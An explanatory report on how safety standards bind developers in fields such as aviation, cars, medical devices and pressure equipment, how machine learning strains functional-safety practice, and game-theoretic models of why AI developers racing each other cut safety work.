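# Safety standards as binding requirements for AI developers, and what happens to safety engineering without them

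## What is a safety standard, and how does it come to bind a developer?

A safety standard is a published document that sets out what a product, or the process of making it, must satisfy to count as acceptably safe. Engineers in aviation, medicine and rail work to such standards. These standards are binding because someone outside the company can penalise it or block the product if the work falls short. A developer can ignore all or part of a voluntary standard without legal penalty. Most safety standards for artificial intelligence are voluntary. People disagree about whether they should remain voluntary for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the disagreement concerns how standards work in industries that already follow them.

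Most standards come from committees of volunteers, not legislatures. *Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025), a study of how American courts use standards, describes industry representatives, academics, technical experts and officials who meet regularly to argue over best practice at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Revised Circular A-119* (2020, with text from 2016), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists what federal agencies should look for when deciding which committees to trust: open participation, a balance of interests, due process, a route of appeal, and consensus, which need not mean unanimity. The circular also excludes codes of ethics and rules of personal conduct from its definition of a standard, so a company's published values don't qualify.

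Balanced representation on standards committees is hard to achieve because companies have most of the expertise and can afford to send people to meetings. Marchant quotes Harry Philo, a plaintiffs' lawyer who in 1965 called codes and standards "industry's attempt to maintain and maximize profits" but still thought them useful to both sides in court. Marchant, who chairs a committee writing a standard on how organisations govern AI, replies that think tanks, charities and universities often have seats too. They do, but filling a seat costs money. *European product act*, a European Parliament briefing (Ashton, 2026), reports that the European consumer body ANEC wants a permanent, independent unit inside the European Commission to replace the present system.

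People also use the word "standard" loosely. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) lists six efforts to define safety standards for AI in different fields. They include a taxonomy, a technical report and a regulator's roadmap. Of these six, only UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, sets requirements against which an assessor could fail a product.

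### Results, procedures and arguments

A performance standard sets a result to be reached in a test and leaves the method to the engineer. To test a bicycle helmet, for example, a laboratory straps it to a metal head, drops it onto a steel anvil and measures the shock, which under the American rule may not exceed 300 times gravity. The maker can use any foam that passes. Because performance standards give makers more freedom, OMB tells agencies to prefer them, where feasible, over prescriptive standards, which dictate materials or construction. Their weakness is that somebody has to think of the test beforehand. Marchant makes this point about self-driving cars, where the dangerous situations tend to be ones nobody anticipated.

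A process standard sets the steps that engineers must carry out and record. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, the owner goes through the menu looking for ways the food could make someone ill, estimates how likely and how bad each one is, sets controls such as a minimum cooking temperature, and logs the fridge readings. The first two steps are a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, with an estimate of severity and likelihood. Many engineering standards then assign each safety function an integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must build it. An inspector can check all this from the paperwork, but the paperwork can be in order even when the kitchen is unsafe.

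A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a hotel wants to run its pool without a lifeguard. It claims that the pool is acceptably safe for adult guests. It argues that an adult can stand up anywhere in the water and that staff will answer the alarm within a minute. Its evidence is a depth survey and a log of alarm drills. If the hotel then books a children's party, the case no longer holds, because the argument covers only adults. UL 4600 likewise requires a written case with claims about hazards, an argument, and supporting test results or analysis. It does not prescribe any engineering method, so much depends on how rigorously the reader challenges the case.

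### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A committee's safety standard binds a developer only when something outside the text makes it compulsory. The ways this can happen differ considerably in who checks compliance and how late they check it.

| Route | Who checks | When | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute or rule cites the standard | Government inspectors | At inspections, before or after sale | Seizure, court orders, recalls |
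| Presumption of conformity | The maker or an independent body, then market authorities | Before sale, then by spot check | A harder proof of safety; withdrawal of an unsafe product |
| Licence or type approval | The regulator | Before the first sale | No approval, no sales |
| Purchase contract | The customer | On delivery or at agreed stages | Rejected goods, lost payment, a lawsuit |
| Insurer or ship classification society | Surveyors | During construction and through the ship's life | Loss of insurance and of business |
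| A court's measure of reasonable care | Judge and jury | After someone is hurt | Damages, sometimes punitive |

A standard becomes binding most directly when a regulation cites it, which American lawyers call incorporation by reference. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this for ISO 13485, a process standard for medical device makers, in *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). The FDA judged the standard substantially similar to its own older rule, so the change did more to align the rule internationally than to make it stricter. The FDA has enforced the standard since 2 February 2026. Only the 2016 edition is binding, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). If ISO revises the standard, the agency will decide whether to amend its rule, which would require a new rulemaking.

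The law can therefore still require an old version of a standard after its publisher has updated it. In a recent copyright case, ASTM, a large American standards body, sued the website UpCodes for posting ten of its standards that building codes had made law. By then ASTM had updated nine of the ten, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). The appeals court thought UpCodes was likely to win. It reasoned that ASTM publishes to inform industry of current best practice, while UpCodes publishes to convey what the law is, as summarised in LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely Fair Use* (2026).

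European Union product laws state essential safety requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a maker who follows the standard gets a legal presumption that the product meets the requirements it covers. The standard is formally voluntary, but a maker who doesn't follow it must prove by other means that the product meets the requirements. The EU's AI law uses the same mechanism. *Presumption of conformity*, by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, cautions that even a standard listed in the Journal may not cover every necessary aspect.

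The presumption of conformity comes from the legal system, not from the standard itself, so the same engineering may qualify for it under one system's rules but not another's. *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025), a British government notice, explains that a product carrying the EU's CE mark gets no presumption under Britain's own rules for having followed a harmonised standard.

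This route also depends on committees finishing their work. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission hopes its October 2026 proposals will cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to them. As a fallback, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", an option industry dislikes. Ashton reports that under a June 2026 deal, the Commission may bypass the standards bodies entirely only as a last resort, and that this power lapses after 48 months.

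Licensing requires the earliest check. An aircraft maker, for example, cannot deliver an airliner until the regulator has approved its design with a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C, an industry standard for airborne software, as one way to show that software meets its rules. A maker may propose a different way but must persuade the regulator that it is as good. Although DO-178C is formally optional, most companies effectively have to use it.

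Customers and insurers can bind a developer to a standard without any regulator. OMB directs federal agencies to use consensus standards in purchasing as well as in rulemaking, and a supplier that signs a contract containing such a standard must meet it. The obligation covers only that purchase. Ship classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, have wider power. They publish construction rules, inspect ships while they are being built, and keep inspecting them throughout their lives. An owner who loses the society's approval, called "class", will usually lose insurance cover and struggle to find cargo. International law now also requires most large ships to meet class rules.

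Finally, a standard can bind a developer through the courts. Marchant surveyed American cases and found that in most states a jury may hear whether a maker conformed to a voluntary standard, as evidence but not proof of whether it took reasonable care. In 1973 an Iowa court held that breaking a private safety code was evidence of negligence but not conclusive. In a 2011 New Jersey case, stairs that fell short of an ASTM standard were enough to send the claim to a jury. Conformance likewise helps a defendant without deciding the case, and Marchant thinks it helps most against punitive damages. However, judges may exclude a standard that does not address the danger in question, and Pennsylvania bars the conformance defence in strict liability cases, where the jury judges the product and not the maker's conduct. A standard enforced only through the courts is weakly binding, because the penalty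 comes only after an injury, and only if the victim sues and persuades the jury.

### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment checks whether a product or process meets a standard. In self-certification, the developer declares conformity itself, subject to later checks. American car makers do this for the federal safety standards, and the regulator may later buy the car, test it and order a recall. The term "self-certification" is slightly inaccurate, because StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, a guide to the American system, uses "certification" only for assessment by independent bodies and calls the maker's own statement a supplier's declaration of conformity.

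Self-certification is cheap and quick, but it is only as reliable as the checks that follow, and the EU does few of them. By Ashton's figures, authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, or about 46,000 products, in a year when 4.6 billion low-value parcels arrived from abroad. In 2025, inspectors examined toys and small electronics from four large online marketplaces and found that 55% broke the rules. The inspectors had picked goods they already thought risky, so the rate is a poor guide to products in general, but it shows that noncompliant products can go on sale when nobody checks them beforehand.

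In independent assessment, an outside body evaluates a product before the manufacturer can sell it. A second body may accredit the assessor by checking its competence. The usual worry is a conflict of interest, since in many schemes the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor. Government approval removes that conflict but requires public staff who understand the technology, and such staff are scarce. Regulators therefore sometimes use delegated certification, in which the manufacturer's own staff do part of the official approval work.

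One form of assessment does not automatically substitute for another. Many medical device makers hold a private certificate of conformance to ISO 13485, but it does not exempt them from FDA inspections. Private auditors visit every year on a three-year plan to assess conformance to the standard, while FDA inspectors choose their visits by risk and assess compliance with the law.

### A pressure vessel on its way to market

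Suppose a European brewery orders a custom steel tank to hold 500 litres of carbon dioxide at up to 20 bar. The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014) regulates such pressure equipment. The designer first multiplies pressure by volume and gets 10,000 bar-litres. The highest hazard category for a gas that is neither toxic nor flammable begins at 3,000 bar-litres, so the tank falls into that category and its maker cannot self-certify.

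The designer then chooses a standard, most obviously EN 13445, the European standard for unfired pressure vessels. It helps to look it up first in the European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2025), because that list includes both references that still give a presumption of conformity and references the Commission has withdrawn.

EN 13445 gives the wall thickness of a cylinder as e = PD / (2fz − P), where P is the pressure, D the inside diameter, f the stress allowed in the steel, and z a factor for confidence in the welds. Suppose P is 2 megapascals (20 bar), D is 700 millimetres and f is 170 megapascals. If inspectors will test the main welds to the fullest extent, z is 1 and the wall needs to be 4.1 millimetres thick, before any allowance for corrosion. If they will test only a sample, z is 0.85 and the wall needs to be 4.9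 millimetres thick, again before that allowance. The maker may therefore do less testing if it uses a thicker wall.

A notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national government, then checks the tank. LRQA, one such assessor, lists the tasks in its *Category and Module Decision Flowchart* (2021). The assessor examines the design file, checks the material certificates, approves the welding procedures, and verifies that the welders and weld testers are qualified. For a one-off tank like this, it also attends the final inspection and the proof test, in which the maker fills the tank with water and raises the pressure to at least 1.43 times the maximum, here 28.6 bar. If the tank holds, the assessor issues a certificate, and the maker signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. If the tank fails, it cannot carry the mark or be lawfully sold to the brewery.

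### What counts as a safety shortcut

A safety shortcut is safety work that engineers skip, shorten or weaken to save time or money, when their profession would expect them to do it. If the tank maker builds the 4.1-millimetre wall, finds that the X-ray crew cannot come until after the delivery date, and ships with only a sample of the welds tested, it has taken a shortcut. A maker that plans from the start to test a sample, and builds the 4.9-millimetre wall, has not taken one, even though it does the same amount of testing.

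Counting the tests therefore won't show whether a company is cutting corners. An engineer with good reason to skip some work bases the decision on a claim about the hazard that another engineer can check, and writes it down before the product ships. EN 13445, for example, allows a designer to omit a detailed fatigue analysis for a vessel that will go through no more than 500 full pressure cycles. The EU directive also requires makers who apply only part of a harmonised standard to state in the technical file which parts they applied. In February 2026, FDA inspectors gained the power to read device makers' internal audits and management reviews, which the old rule had shielded. These records are good places to look for evidence of corner-cutting.

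Real cases are harder to judge because engineers can have a sound technical reason and a deadline at the same time, and a justification written after the decision can look just like one written before it. In a young field, the profession may not yet agree on what it expects. A published standard helps even when nobody enforces it, because it records what a group of practitioners thought the job required. The outcome is weak evidence of whether engineers did the work, since most tanks with untested welds hold and a tank can burst even when everyone did what was required.

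Shortcuts spread because most of them cause no accident. When people gradually come to accept a departure from safe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet, sociologists call it the normalization of deviance. For example, a firm might skip the X-rays of the welds on one tank, see the tank hold for five years, and skip them on the second tank too. By the tenth tank, nobody at the firm thinks of X-rays as part of the job.

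## What does a binding standard make engineers do?

Three process standards govern much of the world's safety-critical electronics and software. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard, which engineers apply to systems ranging from chemical-plant shutdown systems to industrial robots. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. DO-178C, for aircraft software, was developed separately but leads engineers to do similar work.

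Safety standards don't all bind equally. An airliner's software team can hardly avoid DO-178C, whereas ISO 26262 applies to engineers mostly through car makers' contracts with their suppliers. European law does not require ISO 26262, as Ward noted in *a public beta phase ???* (2016), a post on a safety engineers' mailing list. However, the European rules on brakes and steering require similar evidence, and some approval authorities may insist on the standard itself.

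Where one of these standards is binding, the work follows roughly the same order. Engineers search for hazards, grade them, write safety requirements, design the system and verify it. People outside the project review the evidence, and someone decides whether to release the product. Every later change requires revisiting part of the work.

### Grading a braking fault

Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) applied the opening phase of ISO 26262 to an ordinary brake system with anti-lock brakes and stability control. Their study for the American road-safety regulator, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, shows the early steps in detail.

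They began with the hazard analysis. In one method, they took each command that the brake computer or the driver can give and considered what happens if it is missing, unwanted, too early, too late, too strong, too weak, or the wrong length. They found 159 unsafe commands, such as letting the pressure fall for too long at a skidding wheel. In a second method, they started from the parts and found 86 ways of failing and 195 possible faults that could cause them. These results reduce to nine hazards for the whole car, such as loss of control over its forward motion.

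ISO 26262 then grades each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 (an incredible situation) to E4 (a common one).
- Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (they will struggle to, or can't).

A table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, the engineer can get the same result by adding the three digits. A sum of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Anything lower needs only the company's ordinary quality management.

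Becker and colleagues assessed the hazard of the brake system failing while a driver brakes hard on a moderate bend, in heavy traffic, at 40 to 100 km/h. They rated the severity S3 because people could die, the exposure E4 because such situations can make up more than a tenth of driving time, and the controllability C3. The digits add up to ten, so the hazard is ASIL D.

If only the exposure changes, to E2, the sum falls to eight and the grade to ASIL B. The study includes a real case with these ratings, in which the car swerves during an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at high speed. The crash would be just as deadly, but drivers seldom make that manoeuvre. The lower grade removes or relaxes a good deal of the required work.

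| Work under ISO 26262 | At ASIL D | At ASIL B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests showing that each condition in a software decision matters | Highly recommended, so leaving them out needs a justification | Recommended |
| Share of single hardware faults that the design must catch or make harmless | At least 99% | At least 90%, as a recommendation |
| Dangerous random hardware failures | Fewer than one per 100 million hours | Fewer than one per 10 million hours, as a recommendation |
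| Final safety assessment | By someone whose management, resources and release authority are separate from the department's | Advised; anyone but the author of the work may do it |

At ASIL B, engineers must still analyze hazards, write requirements, test, and control changes. ISO 26262 stops requiring these steps only if the hazard's rating drops below ASIL A, where the standard adds nothing to ordinary quality management.

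A lower grade saves the manufacturer money, and the ratings that determine the grade are partly judgement. The analysts never agreed on how to rate unintended acceleration caused by the brake system. One rated a high-speed scenario C2 and another rated it C3, which is enough to move a hazard by a whole level. ISO 26262 limits the scope for convenient ratings by assigning each hazard its worst grade from any scenario, and the study worked through 201 scenarios. To lower a D, a manufacturer would have to argue for a lower grade in every scenario that produced one.

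The grade also depends on what else in the car still works. In their analysis of the brakes, the analysts graded swerving on the assumption that the driver could still steer. They noted that the same swerve might get a higher grade in an analysis of the steering.

IEC 61508 sets a maximum rate of dangerous failure for each of its four grades, SIL 1 to SIL 4. A safety function that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and less than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

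### From requirement to tested code

The nine braking hazards led to eight safety goals, one of which is to prevent insufficient or lost braking in all conditions. From these goals, Becker and colleagues derived 198 safety requirements for the system and its parts, stopping before the design stage. For example, one requirement might be that if a wheel-speed sensor fails, the brake computer must detect the failure within 100 milliseconds, switch off the anti-lock function and light a warning lamp. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal it serves. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement back to its hazard and forward to the part of the design that implements it and the test that checks it.

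*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) summarises the order of preference that IEC 61508 follows in design. Engineers should first design the danger out, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to the user. Brakes show how much the choice of design matters. In a conventional car, the driver's foot still pushes fluid to the wheels if the computer shuts down. Fully electromechanical brakes have no fluid, and Schrade's thesis on them finds that the electrical system must guarantee at least gentle braking at ASIL D. Keeping hydraulic brakes on the front axle greatly reduces the safety requirements on the electrical part.

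DO-178C regulates verification more closely than any other step. It grades software from Level A, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, down to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The table uses the count of objectives from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. Some other counts of the independent objectives are slightly lower.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independence | What the tests must exercise |
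|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Independence here means that someone other than the author does the checking. That person can work for the same company, even in the same office.

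The top-level test requirement is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For example, a rule might let an aircraft's thrust reversers open only if its weight is on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the altimeter reads under ten feet. Two tests, one where the reversers open and one where they stay shut, would satisfy Level B. But the altimeter could read above ten feet in both tests, so a mistake in that part of the rule would go unnoticed. For each condition, MC/DC requires a pair of tests showing that changing that condition alone changes the result. Four well-chosen tests are enough here, out of eight possible combinations. LDRA, another tool vendor, gives an example with six conditions, where seven tests are enough out of 64 combinations.

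Engineers have to write these tests from the requirements, not from the code. They then measure which code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Coverage therefore checks the specification as well as the program. At Level A, engineers must also account for instructions that the compiler added, because the aircraft runs the compiled program, not the source code.

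### Why more testing is not a substitute

Running a product and counting its accidents is an impractical way to find out whether it is safe from rare accidents, because it would take too much use to observe enough of them. A developer could object that the paperwork is a more roundabout method, but counting accidents can't replace it in these cases.

Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of p per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the developer needs a run so long that a car as bad as p would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

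e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years. If one death occurs, the total rises to about 470 million miles. Showing that the car is ten times safer than human drivers would take about 3 billion miles without a death. The target for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems is one per billion flight hours. Proving that by flying would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

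The sum also assumes that the product stays the same. If the developer installs new software after 200 million miles, the old miles count only if the change didn't affect safety. To show that it didn't, the developer has to know what the code does, which can't be learned from the miles.

Developers can get useful evidence sooner from minor crashes and simulation, though neither gives them a death rate. Minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure them much earlier, but a new kind of driver may not have the same ratio of minor crashes to fatal ones. Simulated miles are cheap, but they contain only the situations that somebody thought to simulate.

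Worn parts fail more or less at random, and engineers can estimate how often. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions return. Safety engineers call these systematic failures, and they usually defend against them by making mistakes harder to introduce and easier to find. Standards therefore rely on evidence about how engineers built the product.

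Nobody can measure how much each step lowers the failure rate, which is the weak point of this approach. A developer who meets all 71 objectives at Level A still has no basis for claiming any particular failure rate for the software. Experienced engineers set the amount of work for each grade mostly by careful judgement.

### Where the standard holds up the schedule

Engineers analyse hazards, test and review even without a standard. A binding standard makes the clearest difference when a project team wants to move on and can't.

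One such point is release. Under ISO 26262, the manufacturer needs a finished safety case before it releases a car for production. For the higher grades, it also needs a report from an assessor, who recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. In aviation, the regulator gets involved much earlier. The developer submits a plan for certifying the software, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may examine the project at four stages, starting with the plan. A team that decides late in the project to verify its software differently has to negotiate the change with the regulator.

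Reviewers from outside the project also take time, and the project manager can't tell them to hurry. How independent they must be depends on the grade. IEC 61508 requires an assessor from an independent organisation at SIL 4 but only an independent person at SIL 1. The wording for ASIL D separates the assessor's release authority from the department's. This addresses the most obvious problem, which is that a reviewer who answers to the person responsible for the launch date can't be relied on much.

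Changes may be the most irritating of the three. An engineer who wants to adjust a wheel-slip threshold a week before launch first has to work out which requirements, code and tests the adjustment affects. The team then reruns those tests, updates the safety case and has the result reviewed. For a one-line edit, these steps can take many times longer than the edit itself.

A hurried team that nobody was checking would probably drop this rework first, since the changed product nearly always still works in a demonstration. It would drop independent review next, because review comes late and tends to find problems that take more time to fix. Then it would give up on the last few per cent of test coverage, which often involves code for rare faults that are hard to trigger on purpose. An FAA report on DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, notes that the coverage objectives are often considered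 onerous, in part because the work is labour-intensive and costly.

Without a binding standard, engineers would probably still write the hazard analysis, but they might write it after the design has settled, when it can't change anything. Tests of ordinary functions, such as braking, would be the last to be cut, because customers notice when those functions fail.

### What machine learning breaks

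All of these steps assume that engineers write down what the system should do and then write code that does it. To build a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking with machine learning, engineers instead collect labelled images and let a training process adjust millions of numbers until the outputs match the labels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, describes how this affects safety work. The Bureau of Indian Standards document is an identical edition.

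The first thing engineers lose is a complete specification, because nobody can describe what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, costume and light. The training images take its place, and the network can't learn anything that is absent from them. Engineers can still write a requirement such as "detect pedestrians", but they can't break it down into smaller statements to implement and check one at a time.

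Traceability then fails too. An engineer can point to the lines of code that handle a broken wheel-speed sensor in the brake computer, but can't identify a group of numbers in the detector that handles people in wheelchairs at dusk. If the hazard analysis finds that these people are at risk, engineers can add more pictures of them, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that new data for one risk also affects the measures against other risks. This makes change control much harder. Engineers of conventional systems try to keep safety measures separate so that they can change and retest one alone. After retraining the detector, engineers have no firm reason to assume that any earlier test result still holds.

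Coverage measures also stop being useful. A neural network's code is mostly long runs of multiplication and addition with few decisions, so testing it on one photograph can exercise nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about how it will handle the next photograph. Researchers have proposed other measures, but in 2025 Alur and colleagues still listed the lack of adequate coverage metrics among the problems of testing AI. They added that formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, can give guarantees but has serious trouble scaling up.

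Engineers can still use IEC 61508 to review the software libraries that carry out an AI system's arithmetic, because these are ordinary code. Some of the difficulty is also older than machine learning. A camera can work as designed and still fail to detect objects in fog, which is why the car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any fault. But the trained network, which is usually the reason for using AI, is the part that fits IEC 61508 worst.

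### Attempts at repair

When TR 5469 appeared, the established functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some of them forbade it outright. The report responds by sorting AI components into three classes:

- Class I components can meet the existing standards as they are.
- Class II components can meet them in part, and engineers can close the gap with extra methods.
- Class III components have no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

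It places deep learning models in Class II, which means extra work, or Class III, which means that nobody knows how to do the work.

The report also distinguishes AI by how engineers use it, treating a network that decides when to brake differently from one that only helps diagnose faults or one that engineers use only during development. If engineers isolate the AI so that it can't affect any safety function, the existing standards apply as usual, whatever the AI's class.

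For Class II, much of the repair consists of tying the data to the hazard analysis. The engineers check four things:

1. Every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis has matching data.
2. The test data for each risk cover the reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
3. There are enough test data for each of those situations, and they are diverse enough.
4. The results stay stable when the input varies in ways that a person would consider unimportant.

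For the pedestrian detector, this might mean tagging images by lighting, posture and distance, finding hardly any images of wheelchair users at night, and collecting more. This restores a kind of traceability from hazard to data. The link from the data to the network's behaviour is still missing, and the report acknowledges that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

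Another remedy is to surround the network with conventional software that keeps it within safe limits or takes over when something looks wrong. This works well where the limits are simple, as with a speed governor that caps the AI's speed commands. It works less well for perception, because a supervisor without its own sensors can't detect, for example, a pedestrian the network has missed.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises how TR 5469 models AI components and their behaviour, and considers it an open question how engineers can verify these components at all in safety-critical uses. TR 5469 is also only a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

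Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to change that. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because the general functional safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The new document has three parts. The first contains requirements for engineers to use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, its entry at the German standards body DIN. The second gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, is a collection of examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

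The car industry has gone somewhat further. ISO/PAS 8800, described in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets requirements for choosing AI technology and architecture, handling data and other steps. Engineers use the results to build an argument that the car is free of unreasonable risk.

It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods in detail, such as the deep neural networks that handle most of the perception in automated cars. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so a team that uses an AI coding assistant to write brake code will find little help in it.

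PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which committees can publish faster and with less agreement than a full International Standard. ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026. ISO has dropped a plan to reissue it as a two-part specification and is now writing full International Standards. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Registration comes early in the process, and publication usually takes another two or three years.

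Two supporting DIN reports are at a similarly early stage. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* both give June 2026 as the start of work. The second matters more because requirements for AI are hard to enforce until engineers agree on what to measure.

In the meantime, engineers who put AI into a safety function have to make their own case for it. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote about this in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), a mailing-list post on the TS 22440 work. He says that if an AI safety function failed today, people would ask why the engineer risked using AI. At some point, they may instead ask why the engineer left AI out when it would have prevented an accident. Kindermann reports that some people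 think this change will never happen, and others think it already has for simpler applications.

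## Why would a developer cut safety work that nobody requires?

A company may skip safety work because its managers have calculated that the work costs more than it returns. It can also happen without anyone deciding to cut the work, as engineers slowly get used to doing less. The difference matters to rule-makers because a fine changes the managers' calculation but may have little effect on people who don't think they are cutting anything.

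### When skipping the work pays

Safety work costs money and delays release. Buyers usually can't see whether a developer did it, so they rarely pay extra for it. Much of the harm from an unsafe product also falls on people who neither made nor bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems used to make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product.

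Suppose two firms are about to release competing products. The first to ship gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If they ship together, each gains 5. Full safety work costs 2 and takes long enough that a firm doing it will ship after a rival that skips it. A firm that skips it expects later accidents, recalls and lawsuits to cost it 3.

| | Firm B does the safety work | Firm B skips it |
|---|---|---|
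| Firm A does the safety work | 3 each | A gets −2, B gets 7 |
| Firm A skips it | A gets 7, B gets −2 | 2 each |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 4 more by skipping the safety work, with 7 instead of 3 if B does the work and 2 instead of −2 if B skips it. B faces the same choice, so both skip the work and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had done it.

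Neither firm needs to be reckless for this to happen. Skipping costs a firm 3 and the work costs only 2, so a firm with no rival would do the work and earn 8 instead of 7. What tips the choice is the head start:

gain from skipping = value of the head start + cost of the safety work − the firm's own expected loss = 5 + 2 − 3 = 4

An expected penalty above 4 therefore makes a firm choose to do the safety work. If inspectors catch only one in four firms that skip it, the fine has to exceed 16. Liability also works if it raises the firm's own expected loss above 7, for example by making the firm pay for harm to outsiders. When either rule binds both firms, both do the work and earn 3 each, which is more than they earn without a rule.

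With other numbers, the firms don't need a rule. If buyers take months to choose and the firms split the market evenly regardless of who ships first, the head start is worth nothing. Skipping the safety work then saves a firm 2 and costs it 3, so both firms do the work. They also do it if accidents drive customers away so fast that a firm that skips the work expects to lose 8. But if the work costs 4, the firms earn 1 each when both do it and 2 each when both skip it. A rule would make both poorer, and the only reason for it would be to prevent harm to outsiders.

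It is uncertain how much an AI company gains by being first to market. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) acknowledge that late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some studies find this often outweighs the advantage of being first. Their own analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they describe it as covering the more pessimistic scenarios.

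They list five conditions that make careful development more likely when each firm's best choice depends on the other's:

- Each firm trusts the other to be careful.
- Both gain more when both are careful.
- A firm that is careful alone loses less.
- A firm that skips alone gains less.
- Both lose more when both skip.

Trust does nothing by itself in the game above, because skipping gains 4 whatever the rival does. But suppose buyers shun a careless product whenever a careful one is on sale beside it, which cuts the lone skipper's payoff from 7 to 1. If p is the chance that the rival does the safety work, a firm should do it when

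3p − 2(1 − p) > 1p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

Each firm will now do the work if it is more than two-thirds sure of the other.

Firms that expect to compete again have another reason to do safety work, since a rival can retaliate. Suppose that once either firm skips safety work, both skip it in every later round. A firm that keeps doing the work then gets 3 in each round, while a firm that skips it gets 7 once and 2 in each round after that. Safety work is worth doing if the chance of another round is at least 80%. If the rival takes one extra round to notice, the required chance rises to about 89%. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-round games overstate how hard the problem is. They add that very rapid AI progress would bring the real situation closer to a single round.

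### Models of an AI race

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

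Take the version in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The price is an extra ε chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, s is one half, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If the two teams halve their enmity, s rises to 1 and no races end in disaster.

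The risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. A leader who knows that the runner-up is close will cut as much safety as it takes to stay ahead.

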